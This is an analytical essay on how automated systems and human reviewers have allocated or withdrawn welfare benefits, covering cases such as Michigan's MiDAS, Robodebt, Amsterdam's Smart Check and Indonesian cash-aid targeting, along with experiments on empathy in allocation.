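The program was the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit over the program, describes how it worked. MiDAS looked for mismatches between the wages employers reported and what claimants had told the agency, and sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to claimants whose records didn't match. If a claimant didn't answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, MiDAS recorded that they had intentionally misled the agency. Certain answers had the same result, even from people who said they had not meant to give false information. Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS had no way to establish what a claimant had intended. The program then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, and could take it from tax refunds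 and wages.

The agency ended automatic findings in August 2015 and then reviewed the fraud findings that claimants had not appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the results.

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
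| Program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The Associated Press (2017) reported a higher and better-known figure, 93%, from an earlier review of 22,427 automated cases. The final review covered almost twice as many. In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat, so neither figure is the share of people who were paid correctly. The agency's error was accusing them of fraud and penalizing them for it.

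The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so the 41-point gap may not be entirely due to their work. According to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the cases that staff handled included contact with the claimant. MiDAS treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud, so its own cases probably included many more people who had never seen the questionnaire.

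Suppose that reviewers would reverse 90% of findings against people who never replied and 40% of findings against people who did, whether the computer or an investigator made the finding. If people who never replied made up 90% of the computer's cases and 8% of the investigators' cases, the reversal rates would be 85% and 44%, as in the table, even if the investigators had not improved any findings. These shares are invented, and investigators probably did prevent some errors, but we cannot tell from the table how many.

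The 44% is also high for findings that a person had handled. One reason is that staff applied the same "logic trees" as the program, including the rule that failing to reply counted as fraud. Employees' names appear beside almost every step in the file of Michelle Davison, one of the people who sued. The agency had posted the questionnaire to an address where she said she no longer lived. She phoned in a new address in December 2014, but nobody sent the questionnaire again, and two weeks later the agency found that she had committed fraud. She won a late appeal in 2017.

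Another reason was a bad method of estimating wages. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), issued partway through the review, gives reasons for 6,872 reversals of staff-handled findings. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost her job would appear to have earned about $460 in each of the 13 weeks, including those in which she truthfully reported no wages. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the method. Reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Employers often didn't, so some of these people may have worked while claiming benefits. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency contacted the claimant and learned something new, which it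 might have learned by asking before it made the accusation.

CSG, a consultancy that advised the agency, had proposed keeping an examiner in every case. The program would recommend a decision, and the examiner would need a manager's approval only to disagree with it. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a fraud determination". The agency automated more than CSG had proposed. But even under the proposal, examiners would have found it easier to agree with the program than to disagree, and their employer would have wanted more findings of fraud.

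Michigan has banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. A review led to more than $20.8 million in refunds. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) describes a separate $20 million settlement that people waited nearly nine years to receive.

Australia used the same averaging in a national debt-recovery scheme, now known as Robodebt. Previously, when tax records did not match the earnings a benefit recipient had reported, staff investigated and could ask the employer for pay records. From 2016 the government dropped most of these manual checks. A computer compared the records, and recipients had to find payslips that could be years old. If they didn't, the system spread their annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt. A man who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits would appear to have earned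 A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. A call to his employer would have exposed the mistake, but staff had completed about 20,000 reviews a year by hand, and the new scheme could start that many in a week. In 2019 the government conceded that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful. In 2021 a federal judge approving a settlement put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people.

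### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for attendants to help disabled people at home with eating, dressing and moving. For about 17 years, a nurse visited each person and decided how many hours of help they needed. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, received 56 hours a week based on a nurse's assessment, according to *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020).

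In January 2016 Arkansas replaced the nurse's judgement with a formula called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs. A nurse still assessed each person, but the formula used her answers to place the person in a tier with a fixed number of hours of care, and she could no longer add more. Seven people who sued had each been receiving between 40 and 56 hours a week, and lost 43% of their care on average, although their conditions had not improved (Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven individuals with disabilities continue the legal fight* (2017)). They went without meals, sat in their own waste and risked falls.

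Their lawyer, Kevin De Liban, later wrote in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that about 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts. That figure comes from one side of the case and does not show whether the nurses' awards or the formula's were closer to what people needed overall. The state apparently did not know either, since De Liban told Axios in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that officials had not projected how large the cuts would be.

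Some of the cuts were mistakes. The Verge reported in 2018 that the software vendor had used a version of the formula that left out diabetes-related problems. The vendor had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly reduced their hours. In another case, an assessor recorded that a man had no foot problems because he had no foot.

A nurse could easily have noticed that a man with cerebral palsy had lost hours of care without getting any better, but she could not have known whether the formula was faulty or the state had meant to cut his care. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, nurses did not know how the formula worked, and senior officials testified that they could not explain it and knew of nobody in the department who could. A lawsuit revealed the errors, but few people who depend on an attendant could bring one without free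 legal help.

In May 2018 a county court barred the state from using the formula. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the court found that the department had not given proper public notice of so large a change. The court did not rule that the formula was inaccurate or that a person had to make the decisions, so the state could in principle have adopted it again with better notice.

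Federal officials opposed letting nurses set care hours again. The national Medicaid agency had approved the programme on the understanding that Arkansas would use an "objective tool", and one of its officials wrote that it "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled-care tool*. They had some reason to worry, since two nurses could award different hours to the same person. But a formula can set the default and a nurse can still override it with written reasons, much as supervisors could in Allegheny County.

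Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who designs such assessment systems, recommends a different safeguard. He says in University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* that people already in a programme should keep their old awards or have their care adjusted gradually. This would protect them from a sudden cut even if nobody found the coding errors, but new applicants would still get the wrong number of care hours.

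Arkansas switched to a simpler system in 2019. According to De Liban, the new system classified 30% of recipients as ineligible for any care, and many lost their care hours before they could appeal.

### Officials who could disagree with the computer

From 2014, Polish job centres put each unemployed person's details and interview answers into a program that assigned one of three profiles. The profile determined which kinds of help the person could get, and people in the third profile, whom the program rated furthest from finding work, could get very little. A clerk could change a profile that seemed wrong, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group that studied the system, found that clerks did so in fewer than one case in a hundred.

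That rate alone does not show that the review was nominal, but the reasons clerks gave are stronger evidence. They lacked the time to consider each profile, feared trouble with their supervisors if they changed one, and believed the computer was more objective than they were. Only the last reason is automation bias, which researchers have also studied in the laboratory. Training might make clerks trust the program less, but it would not give them more time or make their supervisors more tolerant.

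The figure could also exclude corrections made without a formal override. A clerk who thought a man deserved more help might record one of his answers more generously to get the profile she wanted. Even so, supervisors in Allegheny County overrode their tool's default far more often, for about one flagged child in five. They had the caller's allegation, which the score left out, and their office treated overrides as part of the job. Poland ended its profiling in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal objected to its legal basis.

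The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit applications for manual checks by an official. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report, the model used nationality as a risk factor, and the official who checked a flagged family received no explanation of the family's high risk score.

Officials can dismiss a warning, or complain about the model, if they know that a family scored high because the mother is not Dutch. But if they know only that the family is "high risk", they have to look for something wrong, and most files contain a missing signature or a late form. The check therefore tended to confirm the initial suspicion, and under the rules of the time, a small error could force parents to repay a whole year's benefit. The state wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned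 over the scandal in 2021 (Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025)).

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam officials knew this history when they began designing Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers in the city read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to the city's figures. The city intended Smart Check to replace the caseworkers' first screening, flag fewer people and be right more often. An investigator would still examine every flagged application.

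The model used 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out age, gender and nationality. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and gave outsiders unusual access to it. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how journalists tested the model and obtained results for different groups of applicants. The table gives their figures for the original version. A wrong flag is a flag on an application that did not warrant investigation.

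| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those whose applications were in order | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. They conflict because the city's experts thought a larger share of the non-Dutch applications worth investigating. The figures imply about 60%, compared with about 47% for Dutch applicants. When groups differ this much, an imperfect model that equalises one measure will generally leave a gap in another. Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row because it wanted each group to bear an equal share of needless investigations.

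The original model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. The city ran it on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants, and had experts check the results. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

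To fix the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation, and more weight to those whose applications had been in order. For Western applicants they did the reverse. Afterwards the two groups had almost equal shares of wrong flags. The gap between parents and people without children grew, but the city had not checked for that. The city's internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating.

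The city then used the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding those who should be flagged. Bias also reappeared in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were also more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

The model performed poorly partly because more than half of the cases in its training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have responded by raising the score at which the model flagged someone. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the model wrongly flagged 160 people from equal numbers of men and women, a 22% difference would mean 88 women and 72 men. A difference of at least 22% would arise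 by chance about 20% of the time with 160 wrong flags, but only about 3% of the time with 480.

It is also unclear how well the pilot compared the model with people. In the Pulitzer Center's version of the story, a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse is right, the only direct evidence on caseworkers' bias comes from before the pilot.

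The project's managers wanted about another year to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later said that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot in which the algorithm "contained enormous bias". Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found that they, like the model in the pilot, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that going back to caseworkers also meant choosing a biased process.

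He has a good argument, since the city held the model to a standard that it did not apply to its staff and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Still, the model was not clearly better in the pilot, and it had to be to justify spending about €500,000 and overriding the objections of the city's own council of benefit recipients and advocates.

The investigators' check did not solve the problem, although nothing suggests that it was just a formality. A flag counts as wrong because an investigator has examined the application properly and found it in order. By then the applicant has already been investigated and has perhaps waited longer for her money. A careful official at the end of the process can stop the harm of being selected from getting worse but can't undo it.

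### Britain and the United States in 2026

The same problem affects a trial by Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which is testing a machine-learning model that selects claims for review. The claims are for Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people on low incomes or out of work. A department spokesperson told IBTimes UK (*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*) that a member of staff will always decide the selected cases. The department also says its reviews have saved £1.7 billion.

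The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21% of reviews uncover a payment error, so the other 79% are needless for the people reviewed, however fair the official is. The lab also says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from abroad. The trial could reduce the number of needless reviews if the new model raised the share that find errors. The DWP would have to publish the rates for each group before anyone could tell whether the improvement was evenly spread.

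The DWP will keep some of the model's criteria secret so that people cannot evade it. Keeping them from claimants is reasonable up to a point, but it would be a mistake to hide the reasons for selecting a claim from staff as well, as the Dutch tax authority did. An official who knows that a claim was selected because of an unexplained bank deposit can ask about the deposit and close the case, whereas without that reason she may have to review the whole claim.

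Staff at the same department have often corrected a computer. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *Unreliable AI usage by DWP* (2025), a tool that the department used for disability benefits between 2020 and 2024 made a correct match in only 35% of cases, and agents had to correct the other 65%. The group says that the tool determined eligibility, though a "match rate" suggests a narrower task. The narrower task may explain why agents corrected the tool so often, since a wrong match is much easier to see than it is to show that a jobseeker belongs in a different profile, and nobody is likely to get into trouble for fixing a bad match. The true rate could be lower than 35%, because a wrong match that an agent accepted would probably count as correct.

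Stricter federal rules impose financial penalties on American states that make too many errors in paying food aid, known as SNAP, which puts states under pressure to automate their checks. The public-radio programme Marketplace reported in November 2026 that states are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems that scan applications for possible mistakes before benefits are paid. Even where a caseworker reviews each warning, the penalties give her employer a reason to want her to act on it.

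These penalties depend on payments, so a family that the state wrongly turns away does not add to the error rate. Suppose 60 of 1,000 applications would lead to a wrong payment, and an AI system flags 200 applications, including 50 of those 60. Caseworkers ask all 200 families for more documents and correct the 50 errors. If a tenth of the other 150 families don't reply in time, 15 families lose food aid to which they were entitled. As in Michigan, failing to reply would count against people who had done nothing wrong. The state's count of wrong payments falls from 60 to 10 and does not include these 15 families.

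States had already begun to demand more proof before these systems spread. In KFF Health News' *A Shrinking Safety Net*, from July 2026, the journalist Margot Sanger-Katz said that the penalties had "spooked a bunch of states" into creating more paperwork. Her interviewer cited an analysis that found nearly half of the people losing food aid were children. AI did not cause that, but it could let a state question many more families with the same staff. A caseworker might settle a discrepancy in five minutes by phoning the family, but if she has 50 warnings to clear in a day, she will probably send a standard letter instead. A state could find out what its caseworkers' checks achieve by phoning a random sample of the families who never answered their letters and counting how many had been eligible.

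## Formulas, village meetings and officials as ways to choose who gets cash aid

An American welfare office can check a family's application against wage records. In poorer countries this is often impossible, because most people who might need help work informally and nobody records what they earn. Governments there often use a formula to choose who gets cash aid, or ask people who know the applicants.

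Cash aid is unusually useful for judging human oversight because governments have let a formula choose recipients in some places and people choose them in others. The Colorado researchers, by contrast, had to estimate what would happen if the score decided alone, because state law did not allow it. Researchers studying cash aid can also survey households' living standards before anyone picks the recipients, so they know how poor the rejected households were. This removes much of the missing-outcome problem.

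### How a proxy means test works

A proxy means test uses a regression to estimate a household's consumption from facts that are easier to check, such as its roof, its vehicles and the number of children. The government fits the regression to an earlier survey that recorded both consumption and these facts. It then collects only these facts from everyone else and pays the households with the lowest estimates.

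Suppose a formula starts at 300,000 rupiah per person per month, adds 40,000 for brick walls and 60,000 for a motorbike, and subtracts 25,000 for each child. A family with brick walls, a motorbike and one child scores 375,000. If the cutoff is 320,000, the family gets nothing. If the father then falls ill and they have to live on 200,000 each, their score stays the same. It falls to 315,000, low enough to qualify, only when they sell the motorbike, although a neighbour would have known about the illness months earlier.

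### The trial in 640 Indonesian villages

In *Targeting the Poor*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012) tested whether neighbours' knowledge leads to better choices of who gets aid. They worked with the Indonesian government in 640 villages, in one neighbourhood of about 54 households per village. About 30% of households received a single payment of 30,000 rupiah, or roughly $3. The number of recipients in each neighbourhood was fixed in advance, and a lottery determined how they would be chosen.

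In the first group of neighbourhoods, government staff recorded 49 facts about every household, and a proxy means test determined the recipients. The test's formulas differed by district and explained an average of 48% of the variation in consumption.

In the second group, residents met to rank every household. A facilitator hung a string across the room, with one end for the poorest household and the other for the best-off. He held up cards with household names in random order, asked who was better off than whom, and placed each card on the string. On average, 45% of households attended, and the ranking took an hour and 40 minutes.

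The third group used a hybrid. A village meeting ranked all households, then government staff visited the lowest-ranked ones, and the formula determined which of those received aid. This reverses the usual form of oversight, because the formula was a check on the villagers' ranking.

A survey before the trial measured consumption in a sample of households. Alatas and colleagues counted an error when a household below the poverty line of about $2 a day (adjusted for local prices) got nothing, or one above it got the money. The table shows the share of households misjudged.

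| Households | Formula | Village meeting | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Richer half of the non-poor | 13% | 16% | 15% |
| Poorer half of the non-poor | 23% | 30% | 28% |
| Less poor half of the poor | 55% | 60% | 58% |
| Poorest half of the poor | 48% | 47% | 47% |

All three methods were more accurate than choosing the same number of households at random, which would have misjudged about 44%, but none was very accurate. Even the formula missed almost half of the very poorest. The meetings misjudged about two more households per neighbourhood than the formula did, mostly households close to the poverty line. The overall difference is significant only at the 10% level. Each neighbourhood had a fixed number of places, which also limited the formula's accuracy by preventing money from moving from richer neighbourhoods to poorer ones. Without that limit, the formula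 would have outperformed the meetings by about six percentage points.

These differences would have had little effect on poverty. Alatas and colleagues simulated a monthly payment of 100,000 rupiah, the size of an existing national programme. The payment would have cut the poverty rate from 33.9% to 31.5% with the formula and to 32.0% with the meetings, a difference that is not statistically significant. The meetings cost less, at $65 per village against $146 for the formula, or $110 against $153 if villagers' time is included.

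The hybrid cost the most, at $166 per village, and was no more accurate than the meetings, perhaps partly because the formula could do little to correct the villagers' rankings. Staff visited only one and a half times as many households as there were places. With 16 places, they visited 24 households, so the formula could reject only 8, and it could not add a poor family that the meeting had ranked as too well off to be visited.

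### Satisfaction and local elites

Villagers liked the meetings much better than the formula. Residents put an average of 1.7 complaints in the trial's comment box in neighbourhoods that used the formula, compared with 0.6 where a meeting decided who got aid. The share of neighbourhood heads who thought the method was appropriate was 57% for the formula, 76% for the hybrid and 94% for the meetings. Ordinary households were also more satisfied with the meetings and wanted fewer changes to the list, but they liked the hybrid no better than the formula.

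This is better evidence than a survey about imaginary human and machine allocators, because people were judging a real list that had determined who got money. Public satisfaction also has practical consequences. In an earlier national programme, which combined local leaders' suggestions with a formula, more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part because of protests over who was on the list. But satisfaction is a poor substitute for accuracy, because a popular list can still leave out a poor family that few people think about.

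To test the common concern that local leaders will reward their friends, Alatas and colleagues randomly restricted half of the meetings to at most seven people, chosen by the neighbourhood head. These meetings were no less accurate than the open ones. Leaders and their relatives were already less likely than other households to qualify under the formula, and the meetings widened that gap by about seven percentage points.

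The hybrid was meant mainly to catch favouritism, and there was little of it here. But a single payment of $3 may be too small to tempt anyone to cheat. Alatas and colleagues also warn that people might learn to manipulate the meetings over time.

### Politicians' nominations in Pakistan

In Pakistan, where more was at stake and the choice was less public, a national programme of cash payments began in 2008, before its planned formula was ready. The government instead gave each elected official 8,000 forms to nominate poor households. Most of the population met the few eligibility rules, such as having no government employee in the household, but the agency in charge still disqualified half of the nominees.

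The government then sent staff door to door to record families' assets, and from 2010 it began replacing the nominations with a poverty score. Three-quarters of the existing recipients lost their payments. Households just above the cutoff could appeal, but the appeal also followed fixed criteria, such as having a disabled member or at least four young children.

*Data, discretion and institutional capacity* (Haseeb and Vyborny, 2020) measured favouritism by comparing politicians' home villages with those of their electoral rivals, which were similar except for the connection to the winner. Under the nomination system, households in the winner's village were about three times as likely to receive payments as those in a rival's village, and members of the winner's clan were six times as likely. The clan's advantage was only about three percentage points, because few households in these villages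 received payments, and it disappeared after the reform.

Ignorance of who was poor probably doesn't explain the politicians' bad choices. Haseeb and Vyborny tested this by looking only at the winners' home villages, where a politician could see who had a solid house or farmland. The reform stopped payments to many of these better-off neighbours and started payments to poor ones, most of whom said they knew the politician personally. This suggests that showing politicians the scores and leaving the choice to them would have achieved less than the reform did, though nobody tried it.

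Even with the formula, households from other clans in the winning politicians' villages seemed more likely to receive payments, perhaps because politicians helped them get the identity cards they needed to enrol. The evidence for this is weaker, and the advantage was not clear in the constituencies with the closest elections.

Haseeb and Vyborny estimate that better targeting raised the programme's welfare gains by 15%, an increase worth about seven times the reform's cost. They also found the share of people who thought government aid benefited ordinary people rose by 10 to 13 percentage points, depending on the estimate. It rose even among wealthy households, which were less likely to receive payments under the new system.

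A formula made aid more popular in Pakistan but was the less popular choice in Indonesia. Much of the difference is probably due to what people compared it with, which was a ranking by their neighbours in Indonesia and a politician's private list in Pakistan. Human discretion takes different forms, so results from one kind of decision-maker are weak evidence about another.

### Phone records in Togo and Bangladesh

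A proxy means test requires someone to visit every household, which Togo could not do when the pandemic struck in 2020. The government had no register of poor families and its last census was nine years old. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the government used phone records instead.

Researchers first used satellite-based wealth estimates to find the 100 poorest districts. They then surveyed a sample of phone users and trained a model to estimate poverty from how people used their phones. They applied the model to every other subscriber in those districts, and the government paid those estimated to be poorest. Payments arrived by mobile money, so people without access to a phone could not receive them.

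The phone model missed 53% of the poorest people it was meant to reach, compared with 59% to 78% for the other options available to the government, such as paying everyone in the poorest areas or in certain occupations. But the researchers could not measure consumption in a phone survey, so they used a proxy means test to decide who counted as poor. The 53% is therefore an error rate measured against another imperfect formula. In a simulated national programme, where they had consumption data, the phone model missed 50% of the poorest people and a well-fitted proxy means test missed 37%.

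When the phone model or its data were 18 months old, the share of payments going to the right people fell by 10% to 14%. That drop would have cancelled most of the model's advantage over choosing recipients by area.

In a later study in southern Bangladesh, *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) compared how well phone data, a conventional formula and community meetings could identify the poorest 21% of households. They used a consumption survey of 5,006 households in 180 neighbourhoods.

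| Method | Share of the poorest 21% found |
|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 52% |
| Phone data | 32% |
| Households' ratings of themselves | 30% |
| Neighbours' private ratings | 28% |
| Community meeting | 26% |
| Random choice | 21% |

The meetings did much worse here than in Indonesia, but the comparison with the proxy means test put them at a disadvantage. The data for the test and the consumption figures came from the same survey in March 2023, while the meetings took place in November. If a family had lost its income over the summer, its neighbours could have correctly ranked it as poor and still been marked wrong. The organisers had also asked participants to identify the households with the lowest "socioeconomic status", not the lowest consumption. Aiken and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy means test was probably better than most governments' versions.

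The less accurate phone model can be the better choice when screening is expensive. Suppose a programme has $5 million and must screen a million households. If home visits cost $3 per household, $2 million is left for payments, and 52% of it (the Bangladesh rate), or about $1.0 million, reaches the poorest. If phone screening costs 20 cents per household, $4.8 million is left, and 32% of it, or about $1.5 million, reaches them. These prices are invented. Using real budgets, Aiken and colleagues estimate that phone data would be the best of the methods for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes.

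However, phone data would be harder for people to check. A villager can tell an official that the motorbike listed on her form belongs to her cousin. The Bangladesh model used 1,578 statistics, including how people topped up their credit and which phone masts they connected to, and neither she nor the official could easily tell which ones were misleading.

### Mistakes or another idea of need

The Indonesian meetings' extra errors are errors only if consumption is the right measure of need, and Alatas and colleagues think the villagers were mostly using a different measure. Among households with the same consumption per person, villagers ranked those headed by widows as considerably poorer. They ranked large households as better off, perhaps because people who live together can share costs. They also ranked leaders' relatives as better off, perhaps because these families may be able to get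 help in a crisis. Consumption measures how a family lives now, but the villagers seem to have also considered how well it could earn a living or survive bad luck.

Other evidence supports this view. Neighbours knew things about each other's consumption that the formula missed, so they were not simply ill-informed. The meetings' rankings also matched people's own assessments of their poverty more closely than the formula's rankings did. Results were much the same for daytime meetings, which more women attended, and evening meetings, which suggests that villagers broadly shared this idea of need.

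But some of the errors look like ordinary mistakes. The facilitator drew the households' cards in random order, yet the first household ranked was about 5.6 percentage points less likely to be misjudged than the last, although this estimate is imprecise (p = 0.11). The meetings did slightly better than the formula at the start of the ranking and worse towards the end, probably because people were tired. A different idea of need would not explain a decline during the meeting. Shorter meetings might therefore have closed some of the gap without villagers having to change their values.

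This defence is harder to make for the meetings in Bangladesh, where the proxy means test matched people's own view of their poverty better than the meetings did, the opposite of the result in Indonesia. The Bangladeshi meetings too favoured widows and widowers, which fits the idea that communities consider more than consumption. Aiken and colleagues also cite a 2025 Indonesian study by Sumarto and colleagues, in which community members used private knowledge of households' particular difficulties. But if people at the Bangladeshi meetings were applying another idea of need, it did not seem to be one that most poor households applied to themselves.

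A government that agreed with the Indonesian villagers about widows could fit the formula's regression to villagers' rankings instead of consumption, much as Obermeyer and colleagues replaced cost with health as their algorithm's target. This would apply the villagers' priorities without a meeting in which people grow tired. The formula might still be less popular than the meetings. Alatas and colleagues found that people were just as satisfied with a meeting when its list closely matched the formula's ranking as when it did not, and no less satisfied when only a few leaders had attended. The villagers seem to have cared at least partly that someone local had made the choice.

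## Experiments on empathy and impartiality in allocation

The Indonesian villagers preferred to have neighbours choose who got cash aid, although a formula was slightly more accurate. Many people want human reviewers for a similar reason. They think the allocation will be fairer because a person will notice circumstances that a score leaves out and will care about the applicant.

This expectation combines three claims about empathy. Empathy may give reviewers information, if applicants tell a sympathetic listener things that the forms don't cover. It may motivate a reviewer to put more effort into a case or depart from the default. And agencies may owe empathy to the people they judge, whatever they decide. One claim can be true without the others. A reviewer might learn nothing new from an interview and still want to help the applicant, and an applicant may deserve a hearing even if it doesn't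 change the result.

### A sick child on a waiting list

The psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues (1995) ran the best-known experiment on empathy as a motive in allocation. American students listened to an interview with Sheri Summers, a terminally ill ten-year-old whom the researchers had invented. She was on a waiting list for a drug that could not save her but could make the rest of her life more comfortable. The researchers asked some students to listen objectively and others to imagine how she felt. They then offered the students a chance to move her up the list, and explained that this would delay treatment for children who had waited longer or were in greater need.

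Peterson (2017) reports in *Is My Feeling Your Pain Bad for Others?* that 73% of the students who had imagined her feelings moved her up. Only a third of those who had listened objectively did so, according to a passage from psychologist Paul Bloom's *Against Empathy* in Hot Air's *Why empathy is bad* (2016).

Both groups heard the same interview, so they had the same information and differed only in how they had listened. The researchers had also told them that other children had stronger claims, so every swap would make the allocation worse under the swap formula. The experiment therefore tests empathy as a motive. It can't show whether a sympathetic interviewer learns useful facts, because the interview offered no useful facts to either group.

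People may show this kind of favouritism even when they know it is unfair. In the other experiment in Batson's paper, students acted as supervisors and assigned workers to tasks. Those who felt empathy for one worker were more likely to favour that worker, but they agreed with the other students that doing so was less fair and less moral. If reviewers are similar, reminding them to be fair may achieve little, because they already know what fairness requires.

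Peterson notes that the waiting-list experiment had a fairly small sample. With 30 people in each group, for example, a 40-point gap would have a 95% confidence interval from about 17 to 63 points, so the effect would still be clear but its size would be uncertain.

Later experiments with the same kind of instruction give less support to the idea that empathy reliably changes behaviour. In one, 474 people each divided €10 between themselves and a stranger. Imagining the stranger's perspective increased their empathy but did not change how they split the money. Another experiment, with 280 students, repeated a different early empathy study. The instruction did not significantly increase helping, although students who felt more empathy helped more.

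Neither experiment repeated the waiting-list choice. In the €10 task, participants who were generous to the stranger gave up their own money, whereas students who moved Sheri up the list gave up nothing and made other children wait longer. An official who allocates housing or nurse visits is in the same position as those students, so she has less personal reason to resist acting on empathy.

Empathy can also change which outcome a person tries to achieve. *Empathy affects tradeoffs between life's quality and duration* (Jenkins, 2019) described accident victims who could stay alive only if they kept suffering. People who had taken a victim's perspective were more inclined to let the victim die than people who had considered the case from a distance. They were also more inclined to end a friend's life than a stranger's.

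These choices concerned one person's life and suffering, not choosing between patients. But if the same preference affects triage, a reviewer might favour a man in agony from a back injury over one with a painless but deadly aneurysm, and so replace the agency's target with her own.

### Using what empathy reveals

Suppose a nurse in the home-visit programme interviews 20 applicants who fell below the cutoff. Five tell her something important that the records omit, and 80% of these five are in serious need, compared with 5% of the other 15. She removes one person from the list for each one she adds, and 20% of those removed are in serious need. If she adds only the five, the programme serves 5 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 3 more people in serious need. But if she feels sorry for everyone she has met and adds all 20, they include 4.75 people in serious need on average and displace four, so the gain falls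 to 0.75.

The interviews revealed the same facts in both cases. Empathy helped the nurse discover who needed a visit, but she also acted on empathy where she had discovered nothing, which cancelled most of the benefit.

An agency could try to keep the information gained from meeting applicants, while limiting the motive to favor them, by dividing the work. One official would interview applicants and write down any new facts, and a second official who had not met them would decide whether those facts justified a swap. The second official could not ask follow-up questions, and a vivid report might still sway her. None of the experiments here tested this arrangement, though it would be easy to add to a trial like Batson's.

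### Whether empathy can be widened

Bloom uses Sheri's case to argue that empathy can clash with other moral values. In Carnegie Council's *Against Empathy* (2016), he also says that some acts, such as cheating on taxes, seem wrong even though they have no identifiable victim. Allocation often lacks an identifiable victim too, because the reviewer may never learn who lost a place.

A related worry is that people empathise more easily with those who resemble them. *Your pain is not mine*, a critique of empathy in medicine, cites brain scans by Xu and colleagues in which Chinese and white participants responded less strongly to painful stimulation of faces of another race. Reviewers who acted on such a difference would create an unwarranted disparity. However, as Peterson points out, Xu's participants made no decisions, and the strength of their brain responses did not match how empathetic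 they said they were.

Peterson examines five studies that Bloom or the philosopher Jesse Prinz cites against empathy, and finds that only the waiting-list experiment gives significant evidence that a prompt to empathise can produce immoral behaviour. In another of the studies, by Kogut and Ritov, people gave more to one identified sick child than to a group of eight. Their own distress explained the difference, but their ratings of sympathy and compassion did not. It is debatable whether giving $80 to one child is worse than giving $10 to each of eight. Sheri's case in the waiting-list experiment is clearer because the researchers had said who had the stronger claims.

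His main reply is that people can change how they empathise. He cites research showing that medical students' empathy declined during training, and that teaching doctors to empathise improved how patients rated them. He thinks Bloom and Prinz's case against empathy fails if empathy isn't a fixed trait, and that people should cultivate it as one virtue among several, alongside rational reflection.

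The evidence shows that empathy can rise or fall, but fair allocation needs empathy to be spread more evenly across people. A doctor whose patients find her warmer after a course may be no more concerned about people who are not her patients. She could become less impartial if her empathy for her own patient grows while her concern for everyone else stays the same. *Paradoxes of person‐centred care* warns of this risk in nursing and medicine, where empathy is a core part of good care but can draw attention from other people to one patient.

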